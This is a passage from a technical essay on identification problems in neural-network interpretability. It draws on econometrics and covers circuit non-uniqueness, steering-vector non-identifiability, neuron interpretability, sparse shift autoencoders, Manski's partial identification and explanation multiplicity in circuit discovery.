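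*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score AI answers during training, attempts to check patches automatically. It fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations and flags any patched activation more than 2 units from the centre, where distance is scaled by how much the component usually varies. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the effect is below a tenth of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise. This rule is weak because a patch can have no effect in one context and a large one in another, as with the signal for class C. The distance threshold is also doubtful for large components. By the library's formula, a typical natural activation with 768 normally distributed numbers is about 28 units from the centre, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything.

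### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues asked how many explanations remain possible when researchers can run every experiment. They trained tiny networks on logic tasks so that they could search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first ran every possible circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted. In this network, 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each of these circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

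They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and accepted a mapping from an algorithm to neurons if every interchange intervention had the right effect. Both algorithms had mappings that passed, 159 in total, counting only minimal ones. The experiments therefore did not determine which algorithm the network implements or which neurons implement it.

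Some of these alternatives are only differences in notation. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every mapping. One matching algorithm computes "at least one input is true" and "not both are true", then requires both to hold. Another computes "neither is true" and "both are true", then requires that neither holds. The two algorithms use the same neurons and differ only in which state of each neuron counts as true, which is a normalisation. The location of "at least one" is more substantively ambiguous, because two different neurons carry it, and it would be wrong to identify either as the only one that does.

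Running a circuit with the rest of the network deleted is also a weak test, because the network never operates that way. The test shows that the circuit can compute XOR, but not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify whatever they leave out, for instance by showing that it has no causal effect. They doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would help much, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation.

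The number of explanations grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

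Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, with no significant change beyond that. A network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Noisy training inputs roughly halved the number of circuits, from 52 to 29 on average, but increased the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

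It is unclear what this implies for language models, which are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues tested one bigger network, which has two layers of 128 neurons and distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if it has any. But those final layers have only three neurons each, like the toy networks, and the network performs only one task. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

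### Can a rerun answer a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, such as using a probe to predict refusal from activations. The next is intervention, such as showing that changing those activations makes refusal more common across a set of prompts. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case, such as what change to a model's activations would have made it refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Evidence from one rung does not generally support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

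They also say that counterfactuals, which they describe as questions about what the model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention, are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That claim is too strong as stated. To answer a counterfactual about a person, an economist needs to know everything else that affected that person's outcome. For a network, everything else is the prompt, the weights and the random seed, and a researcher can save all of them. If the researcher specifies which activations to change and their new values, rerunning the network with those changes answers the counterfactual.

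The difficulty returns when a researcher asks what the output would have been if a concept had been present. In the two-number example, changing h₁ from −1 to 1 has no effect, while patching along (1, 1)/√2 has a large one. Both reruns are exact, but their results differ because the researcher has not established which change corresponds to the concept. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when activation patching in a language model amounts to a true counterfactual.

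They also place necessity on the top rung, because it concerns whether the output for a given input would have been different without some component. Researchers can test this too by rerunning the network, once they decide what to hold fixed. Suppose that deleting a component activates a backup. If the backup is free to respond, the output stays the same and the component was not necessary. If the researcher freezes the backup in its original, inactive state, the output changes. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Neither shows that the component is the only one that could have produced the behaviour, because showing that requires searching the alternatives.

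Reruns also cover only the prompts the researcher has tried. A claim that a component causes refusal on jailbreaks nobody has written yet is an inference, as a claim about untested cases would be in economics.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make one for formality, they collect pairs of prompts that differ in formality and subtract the average activation for the informal prompts from the average for the formal ones. They then add some multiple α of this difference, v, to the activations while the model writes. Joshi and colleagues accept that this controls the model's behaviour, but they do not accept that v must be the model's own variable for formality.

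Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many vectors have the same effect. For small α, the output scores are approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where the matrix J records how each score responds to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. If the later layers depend only on h₂, for example, then (0, 1) and (5, 1) are equally good steering vectors, although they point in very different directions.

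The proof needs one such v₀ that works for every prompt, even though J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that large models often have directions with little effect, but the proof requires a direction with no effect. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that every later component ignores in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8, and found none. The theorem may therefore describe only an approximate equivalence.

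Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, on five traits including formality and sentiment. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text. The average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. In a larger test with 50 random vectors for each trait, the average difference exceeded the threshold in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. Each random vector had length one, so it would barely have changed the steering vector's direction if the steering vector was much longer.

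Their most striking result compares two ways of finding the vector. For sentiment in Llama, the average difference and the direction of greatest variance were about 123 degrees apart, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Very different vectors may have the same effect, or neither may have much effect. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares the vectors with each other and not with an unsteered model. The sign of the direction of greatest variance is also arbitrary. If the approximation above holds, reversing that vector would reverse its effect, so the scores would still agree only if both effects were small.

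Vectors that match on one classifier may still differ in other ways. Miller and colleagues show how this happens when features overlap. If two unit-length feature directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units of the first also adds 3 units along the second. A vector that makes text more formal might therefore also make it less truthful, and a formality classifier would not detect the drop in truthfulness. Miller and colleagues reduced the overlap by penalising it in an SAE and then retraining the language model around that SAE. They could then replace a feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a word problem, and the model wrote about Aquaman but still got the right answer.

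## Restrictions supported by architecture or by designed variation

Economists can trust that draft numbers were random because they know how officials drew them. Interpretability researchers who assume sparsity or linearity seldom have such knowledge, since nobody can look up how many concepts a network combines or how it stores them. But they know how engineers designed the network and which inputs they chose to run, and either can support an identifying restriction.

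### Axes fixed by the architecture

A standard layer of neurons takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies the same function to each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the sums are (3, −1), ReLU turns them into (3, 0).

Listing the neurons in the opposite order gives (−1, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3), and restoring the order gives (3, 0) again. Doubling the first sum and tripling the second gives (6, −3), which ReLU turns into (6, 0), and undoing the scaling gives (3, 0). Reordering and positive rescaling commute with ReLU, meaning that the result is the same whether they are applied before or after it.

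Rotating the axes does not commute with ReLU, so a layer that applied ReLU along rotated axes would compute something different. For example, the vector (3, −1) has coordinates (1.41, −2.83) on axes rotated by 45 degrees. ReLU changes these to (1.41, 0), which is (1, 1) on the original axes. Applying ReLU along the original axes gives (3, 0).

The only changes of axes that commute with ReLU are those that reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. Let M be an invertible matrix that commutes with ReLU, and let eᵢ be the activation with 1 on neuron i and 0 elsewhere. ReLU sends −eᵢ to zero, so it must also send −Meᵢ to zero, which means that column i of M has no negative entries. ReLU sends eᵢ − eⱼ to eᵢ, so it must send Meᵢ − Meⱼ to Meᵢ, which is possible only if columns i and j are never positive in the same row. Since M is invertible, each row therefore has exactly one positive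 entry, and these entries lie in different columns.

Those two changes are normalisations, so the neurons form a distinguished basis. The activations alone would fit any axes, but the next step of the computation singles out the neurons, and researchers know that step because engineers wrote it.

Many current language models use gated neurons. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes the first through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the second, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Reversing the signs of the second sum and the neuron's output weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so the choice of which sign counts as positive is also a normalisation. Rotating the neuron axes still changes the computation.

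The architecture does not give the residual stream a preferred basis. Components read the stream through weighted sums, as linear probes do, and these sums do not change if the stream and the weights are rotated together. Many models also divide the stream by its length, which rotation does not change. Rotating everything that components read from the stream and write to it would therefore leave every neuron's activation and the network's outputs the same. Researchers who look for directions in the residual stream need some other reason to prefer one set of axes.

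### Whether neurons have meanings

The basis that an architecture singles out may not be meaningful. For example, a layer with two neurons might produce (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a boat and (1, 1) for a car. Even though the architecture rules out rotating the axes, no neuron stands for cats, because the first neuron responds to cars as well. Later layers can still tell all three apart.

For years most researchers thought that individual neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated concepts. In 2023 Anthropic called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, citing one in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu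 and Batson, 2026) still describes each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this view rests on misread evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Re-examination found that nothing later in the network used that combination of neurons. Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in Inception's late layers to weak tools and a flawed architecture. In a network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but none that combined unrelated things.

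Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B examined neuron poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures do not measure the same thing because the models, tools and criteria have all changed.

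The 90% also depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor considers, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards such growth as ordinary generalisation, but a stricter judge could count three jobs. The audits are therefore more useful as evidence against arbitrary mixing than as a count of concepts.

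In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used tests that depend less on such judgements. They had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then used the descriptions to predict what the neurons would do. A model given only the description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that do mix unrelated functions.

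They also deleted the weakest 92.2% of activations for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This model divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses a few groups at a time, so the 320 neurons that remained came from 4,096 that the model had already selected. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models with the same limit on error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, which leaves a researcher far more neurons to read for each token.

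### What a neuron adds

Most earlier studies asked which inputs activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap asked what a neuron contributes to the output, which is a different estimand. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. To read that vector, they used the J-lens, a linear map computed by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes at one layer affect later ones.

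One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs alone would suggest two unrelated topics, and the automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

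The 1% covers only concepts contributed at once, so it does not refute Turner and colleagues, who say that a neuron's role depends on context. A neuron could contribute one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes without ever contributing both together. The measurement also relies on the lens, and therefore on linearity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average behind the J-lens, and they propose a version that handles those positions better.

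Practical tests offer some support that does not depend on interpreting the vectors correctly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as vectors from trained methods.

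Engineers can also give a network a distinguished basis it did not have before. Miller and colleagues retrained a language model around an SAE at one layer, so all the information in the residual stream there had to pass through the SAE's dictionary. The TopK rule, like ReLU, does not commute with rotating the axes, so the dictionary's directions became part of the computation. When they also penalised overlap between these directions, accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall significantly. But this is evidence about the retrained model, and the original may have used other directions.

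### Does fixing the basis fix the circuit?

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, several groups of neurons may explain the same answer. In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 related neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has little effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

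The first experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying the relevant information. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals, and Yavuz measured the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly vary between questions, so the model depends on them without using them to store anything about a particular capital, such as Paris.

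The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, whose answer is Simba. Across three models, this made the first step's answer score higher than the right one in 28 of 32 cases, whereas copying random neurons never did. For the Lion King question, the smallest subsets sufficient for this effect had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each sufficient.

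Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, but simple arithmetic could explain the pattern. If each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, any five can overturn a margin of 2.2, and the 12 include two separate groups of five. Overturning a margin of 4 takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine out of 12 must overlap. Yavuz found that the effects of neurons do approximately add up.

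The experiments therefore determine how much each neuron contributes on a given question, but not which neurons are "the circuit". The rival circuits here come from pretrained language models, though small ones, whereas those of Méloux and colleagues came from toy networks. The groups were also fairly specific, with similar effects when Yavuz reworded a question and much weaker effects on other questions. But copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin by 85–92% at the median, so part of the original effect is general disruption rather than the transfer of "Simba".

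### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The architecture supplies units whose meanings researchers must then discover. Researchers can instead start with concepts and look for the directions that encode them, but without restrictions they cannot identify those directions from any amount of unlabelled data. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent hidden causes cannot be recovered from the data alone if the function that turns them into data can take any form. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 for methods meant to learn a separate coordinate for each hidden cause.

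A simple case shows why. Let the sentiment s and the topic t of a review be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Then

s′ = (s + t)/√2 and t′ = (t − s)/√2

are also independent and standard normal. If some function of s and t generates the reviews, another function of s′ and t′ generates exactly the same reviews with the same probabilities. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, even though s′ mixes sentiment with topic. The argument extends to other continuous distributions, because we can stretch each variable until it is normal, turn the axes, and stretch back.

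If the data also include pairs of reviews with the same sentiment but different topics, only t changes within each pair, whereas both s′ and t′ change. A researcher who knows that few causes change within each pair therefore has a reason to prefer s and t. Causal representation learning studies which data and assumptions make hidden causes recoverable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that it usually requires observations under several different interventions on those causes.

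### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method. An ordinary SAE relies on each text containing few concepts, whereas a sparse shift autoencoder relies on few concepts differing between two texts. In the paper's example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three of their five concepts.

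The method assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, x = Ac, where c lists the amount of each concept. The difference between two activations is then

x̃ − x = A(c̃ − c),

and concepts that stay the same drop out. The encoder takes weighted sums of this difference, the decoder rebuilds the difference from them, and training limits how many sums are nonzero on average. Activations may encode far more concepts than they have dimensions, but the theorem requires only that the directions of the concepts that change be linearly independent.

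The proof first omits the limit on the average number of changing concepts. If the changes are varied enough to span every combination of concepts, exact reconstruction then determines them up to an invertible linear remixing, which is the ambiguity in x = (DM)(M⁻¹z). Adding the limit rules out every remixing except reordering and rescaling, because any other would make more coordinates change on average than the limit allows. This step requires researchers to set the limit to the true average and to have sufficiently diverse pairs. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

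If half the pairs change only sentiment and half change only topic, each change takes one coordinate to describe on the true axes and two on axes turned by 45 degrees, so a limit of one coordinate per pair excludes the turned axes. But if sentiment and topic always change together, by independently varying amounts, both sets of axes need two coordinates, and the number of coordinates no longer distinguishes the true axes from the turned ones.

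Identification also fails if topic never changes without sentiment. Let half the changes be (a, 0) and half (a, b), where sentiment comes first. The true axes need 1.5 coordinates on average. Since

(a, b) = (a − b)(1, 0) + b(1, 1),

a researcher could take (1, 1) as the topic direction and still need only 1.5. The labrador feature raised the same difficulty, because it was active only when the dog feature was.

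Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives a correlation score that equals 1 when each learned coordinate matches one labelled concept, apart from order and scale. The ready-made SAE is GemmaScope, which was trained on a large general dataset. The linear probe had access to the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Ready-made SAE | Linear probe |
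|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is largest where the theory predicts one, which is when two concepts are correlated across texts but change separately within pairs. The pairs then contain information that single texts lack. On these data, SAEs trained from scratch scored 0.50–0.55, no better than the ready-made one. On refusal, the advantage is negligible, and a probe trained with labels does much better.

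The method's steering vectors also transferred to new material. A direction for French learned from words about occupations worked on words for household objects, while the SAEs did no better than simple baselines. However, successful steering is weak evidence of identification. Steering improved when the autoencoder had more coordinates than there were changing concepts, even though the correlation score fell substantially.

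### Who chooses the variation

Paired texts resemble a natural experiment because in both, the conclusion rests on knowing how the variation arose. Economists usually have to accept the variation that a lottery or a new law provides. Interpretability researchers can write their own pairs, as an experimenter would, but they must still assume that they changed only what they meant to change. If every French text in a dataset were also longer than its English partner, the direction for French would include length. Researchers who suspect this can add short French texts.

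They can do so only for concepts they have thought of. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet near them.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that researchers could sample any two texts from a dataset instead of writing pairs. The variation would then come from people who wrote the texts without regard to what it might identify. Two unrelated sentences probably differ in most respects, so it is harder to assume that only a few concepts change between them. Over a whole dataset, the number of changing concepts could exceed the number of dimensions. The dataset may also contain few negative reviews of some topics, which would leave sentiment and topic entangled.

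The choice of pairs also determines the estimand. The autoencoder can recover a concept only if that concept changes within some pair, however often the network uses it. Similarly, an instrument identifies effects only for the people whose treatment it changes.

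## Reporting what the evidence leaves undetermined

When neither a network's architecture nor a designed comparison singles out one answer, a researcher can still report the range of answers that remain, an approach called partial identification. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) explains it using the problem of missing data.

Suppose that a survey puts a yes-or-no question to a random sample of people, that half of them answer, and that 80% of those say yes. The share of the whole population who would say yes is

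0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × x,

where x is the share among people who don't answer. The survey provides no information about x, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall share lies between 40% and 90%. The width of this range equals the proportion of missing answers, so a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. To say anything more precise, the analyst has to assume something about the people who didn't answer.

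| Assumption about people who did not answer | Overall share saying yes |
|---|---|
| None | 40–90% |
| No more likely to say yes than those who answered | 40–80% |
| Also at most 20 points less likely | 70–80% |
| Exactly as likely | 80% |

Researchers often skip to the last row of the table, which follows if answers are missing at random. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. He calls the trade-off in the table the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable. The law is almost a matter of logic, because adding an assumption can only make the whole set harder to believe. It doesn't measure how much credibility is lost with each added assumption.

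Some assumptions narrow the range by letting researchers combine several sources. In one of Manski's examples, three doctors' patient records give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for the probability of survival. If the probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, which means between 50% and 60%. The two widest ranges set these limits. If the ranges had not overlapped, the assumption would have been false.

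### Whether a range can guide a decision

Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact conclusions that rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions, much as Sims had called the identification of large models incredible. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) cites the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicted in 2017 that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office warned that such estimates were uncertain but gave no range.

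Manski also rejects the common habit of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. He knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. If he is right, researchers who assume sparsity need evidence that networks are sparse, and can't rely on a general preference for simplicity.

The usual objection is that wide ranges are useless. When Manski presented early results in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that clients need a single number. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, but later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

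This objection is strongest for causal effects. Suppose half of a group of patients took a drug. Of those who took it, 60% survived, and of the others, 40% survived. If everyone had taken the drug, between 30% and 80% would have survived, and if nobody had, between 20% and 70%. The average effect of the drug is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points. Without further assumptions, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero for an outcome such as survival.

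Manski replies that a planner can choose without settling on a single number, by comparing the largest loss each choice could cause. Giving everyone the drug could lower survival by 40 percentage points, if 30% survive with it and 70% would have survived without it. Giving it to nobody could lower survival by 60 points. Under the minimax-regret rule, the planner makes the choice with the smaller maximum loss, which is to give everyone the drug. If the planner can treat patients differently, then under the same rule the planner gives the drug to 60% of them, which limits the loss to 24 points whichever option is better.

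Other rules can lead to different choices. The maximin rule considers only the lowest survival rate each choice could produce. If a new treatment could save anywhere from 10% to 90% of patients and the old one from 20% to 30%, maximin favours the old treatment and minimax regret favours the new one. Hausman's client can therefore act on a range, but must first choose a rule. Manski accepts that the resulting choice is only reasonable, not provably optimal.

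Manski also criticises economists who report the effect on compliers. In his view, they replace the question that matters to policymakers with one that has a precise answer, when they could have reported a range of answers to the original question. Imbens's example of the two drug trials is a good reason to report both the effect on compliers and the range.

### How far an assumption can fail

Manski starts with few assumptions and adds more. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that a researcher can also start with assumptions strong enough to give one answer and then weaken them. Leamer computed extreme bounds by varying the list of variables in a regression, whereas newer methods vary how badly an identifying assumption is allowed to fail.

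Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, relaxed exclusion restrictions in this way. In the earlier lottery example, the estimated effect on compliers was 0.8/0.4 = 2.0. If winning itself adds g to everyone's outcome, the effect is (0.8 − g)/0.4. An analyst who believes only that g is between −0.2 and 0.2 can report an effect between 1.5 and 2.5. The effect is positive as long as g is below 0.8. Conley and colleagues studied retirement plans, demand for margarine and the returns to schooling, and found that two of the three results were still informative after they substantially relaxed the restriction.

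*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) develops a method for difference-in-differences. In its best-known version, the analyst measures how far the trends in the two places diverged before the policy and assumes that any later divergence not caused by the policy was at most M times the largest earlier one. Setting M to zero gives the usual parallel-trends assumption and a single estimate.

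Suppose health insurance coverage rises 5 percentage points more in states that expand Medicaid than in other states, and the largest divergence in any earlier year was 2 points. If the trends would have diverged by at most M times that earlier maximum without the expansion, then, ignoring sampling error, the effect of the expansion is between 3 and 7 points when M is 1, and between 1 and 9 when M is 2. The range reaches zero when M is 2.5, so a reader who thinks the trends could have diverged by more than 2.5 times the earlier maximum should not conclude that the expansion raised coverage.

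The ranges must also allow for sampling error. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the ranges tend to be wider when the earlier divergence is poorly measured. Conventional tests of earlier trends, by contrast, are more likely to be passed when the data are noisy, because a violation is harder to detect.

A result's breakdown value is the largest M at which it remains statistically significant. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, reports breakdown values of 0.30 for the effect on daily comments and 0.50 for the effect on the number of people commenting. These values are low, since neither effect would remain significant if the later divergence were as large as the largest one before the change.

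The method can't establish which values of M are reasonable. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends it so that analysts can give some earlier periods more weight than others, but they then have to justify the weights as well as their choice of M.

### Reporting a subspace instead of its axes

Interpretability researchers can also repeat an analysis under different conditions and report what stays the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 directions and, for each activation, used the 64 with the highest scores. The training data and its order were the same for every SAE, so only the starting weights differed.

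For each feature in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Deleting unstable features damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to allow for how rarely they are active. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

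The same unstable features seldom reappear individually, but together they span much the same subspace in every run. The leading directions of one SAE's unstable features describe a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own leading directions do.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that activations have four numbers, and that one run finds features along the first three axes. Another run finds

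(2, 2, −1, 0)/3, (2, −1, 2, 0)/3 and (−1, 2, 2, 0)/3.

No feature from one run has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature from the other, so none of them match at the usual threshold. But both sets span the same subspace, which consists of all activations whose fourth number is zero. The part of the activation (3, 3, 0, 5) in this subspace is (3, 3, 0, 0) in both runs. The runs differ only in how they divide it among their features, with coefficients of 3, 3 and 0 in the first and 4, 1 and 1 in the second.

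The same holds for any invertible remixing x = (DM)(M⁻¹z), because it changes the directions but not the set of activations they span. If the descriptions that fit equally well differ only by such remixing, the evidence identifies the subspace but not its axes. Deleting the whole subspace then has the same effect whichever run's axes are used, while the effect of deleting "the first feature" depends on the run.

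The subspace may still be an incomplete answer. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers partly recovered the 20 by grouping inputs on which just one unstable feature was active, so the data in this experiment contained information about the true axes that the SAEs did not use.

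In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively span about 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Naming the unstable features' subspace is therefore much less informative than naming a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that remixing may not explain every unstable feature.

The sparsity rule also affects how many features count as stable. SAEs trained with a penalty instead of the TopK rule had almost no unstable features, but their reconstructions were less accurate. A control experiment gives better evidence that the stable features reflect something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well.

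### Circuits that change with the settings

The circuit a researcher finds can depend on the researcher's settings as well as on chance, which matters if regulators are to rely on circuits. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. An amendment postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, July 2026). *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often analysts using the same tool on the same model would produce different statements for this documentation.

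Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. The plan combined seven methods of finding circuits, seven ways of ablating the rest of the network, four kinds of altered prompt, four measures of success, three size thresholds, two prompt formats and five samples of prompts. All these options came from published software. Excluding redundant combinations left 18,480 specifications. One method crashed every time, which reduced the number to 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so the results come from the remaining 7,561.

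A fixed rule turned each circuit into one of nine statements about whether early, middle or late layers dominate and how many components are involved. Two specifications chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% if all nine had been equally common. The most common statement, produced by 41% of specifications, was that the behaviour is spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, produced by 28%, was that it is concentrated in a few components, mainly in late layers.

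Some of this disagreement arises because the specifications have different estimands. For example, one measure of success is what the model loses without the circuit, and another is what the circuit can do alone. Using the same measure throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, a larger reduction than fixing any other setting produced.

Circuit size accounts for more of the disagreement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, depending on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers dominate. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the methods find more than noise. Without this control for size, random circuits disagreed less often than discovered ones, in 67.7% of pairs compared with 73.2%.

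Disagreement varied widely with circuit size, which the averages don't show. With the original statements, discovered circuits of equal size disagreed in 34–58% of pairs at sizes up to 2,000 connections, and never at 5,000 or more. They disagreed less than random circuits at sizes up to 200, but more from 500 to 2,000. A large random circuit includes nearly every component, so it almost always leads to the same statement. Agreement between large circuits is therefore weak evidence that anyone has located the behaviour.

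All these results come from one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it.

### Different circuits, same computation?

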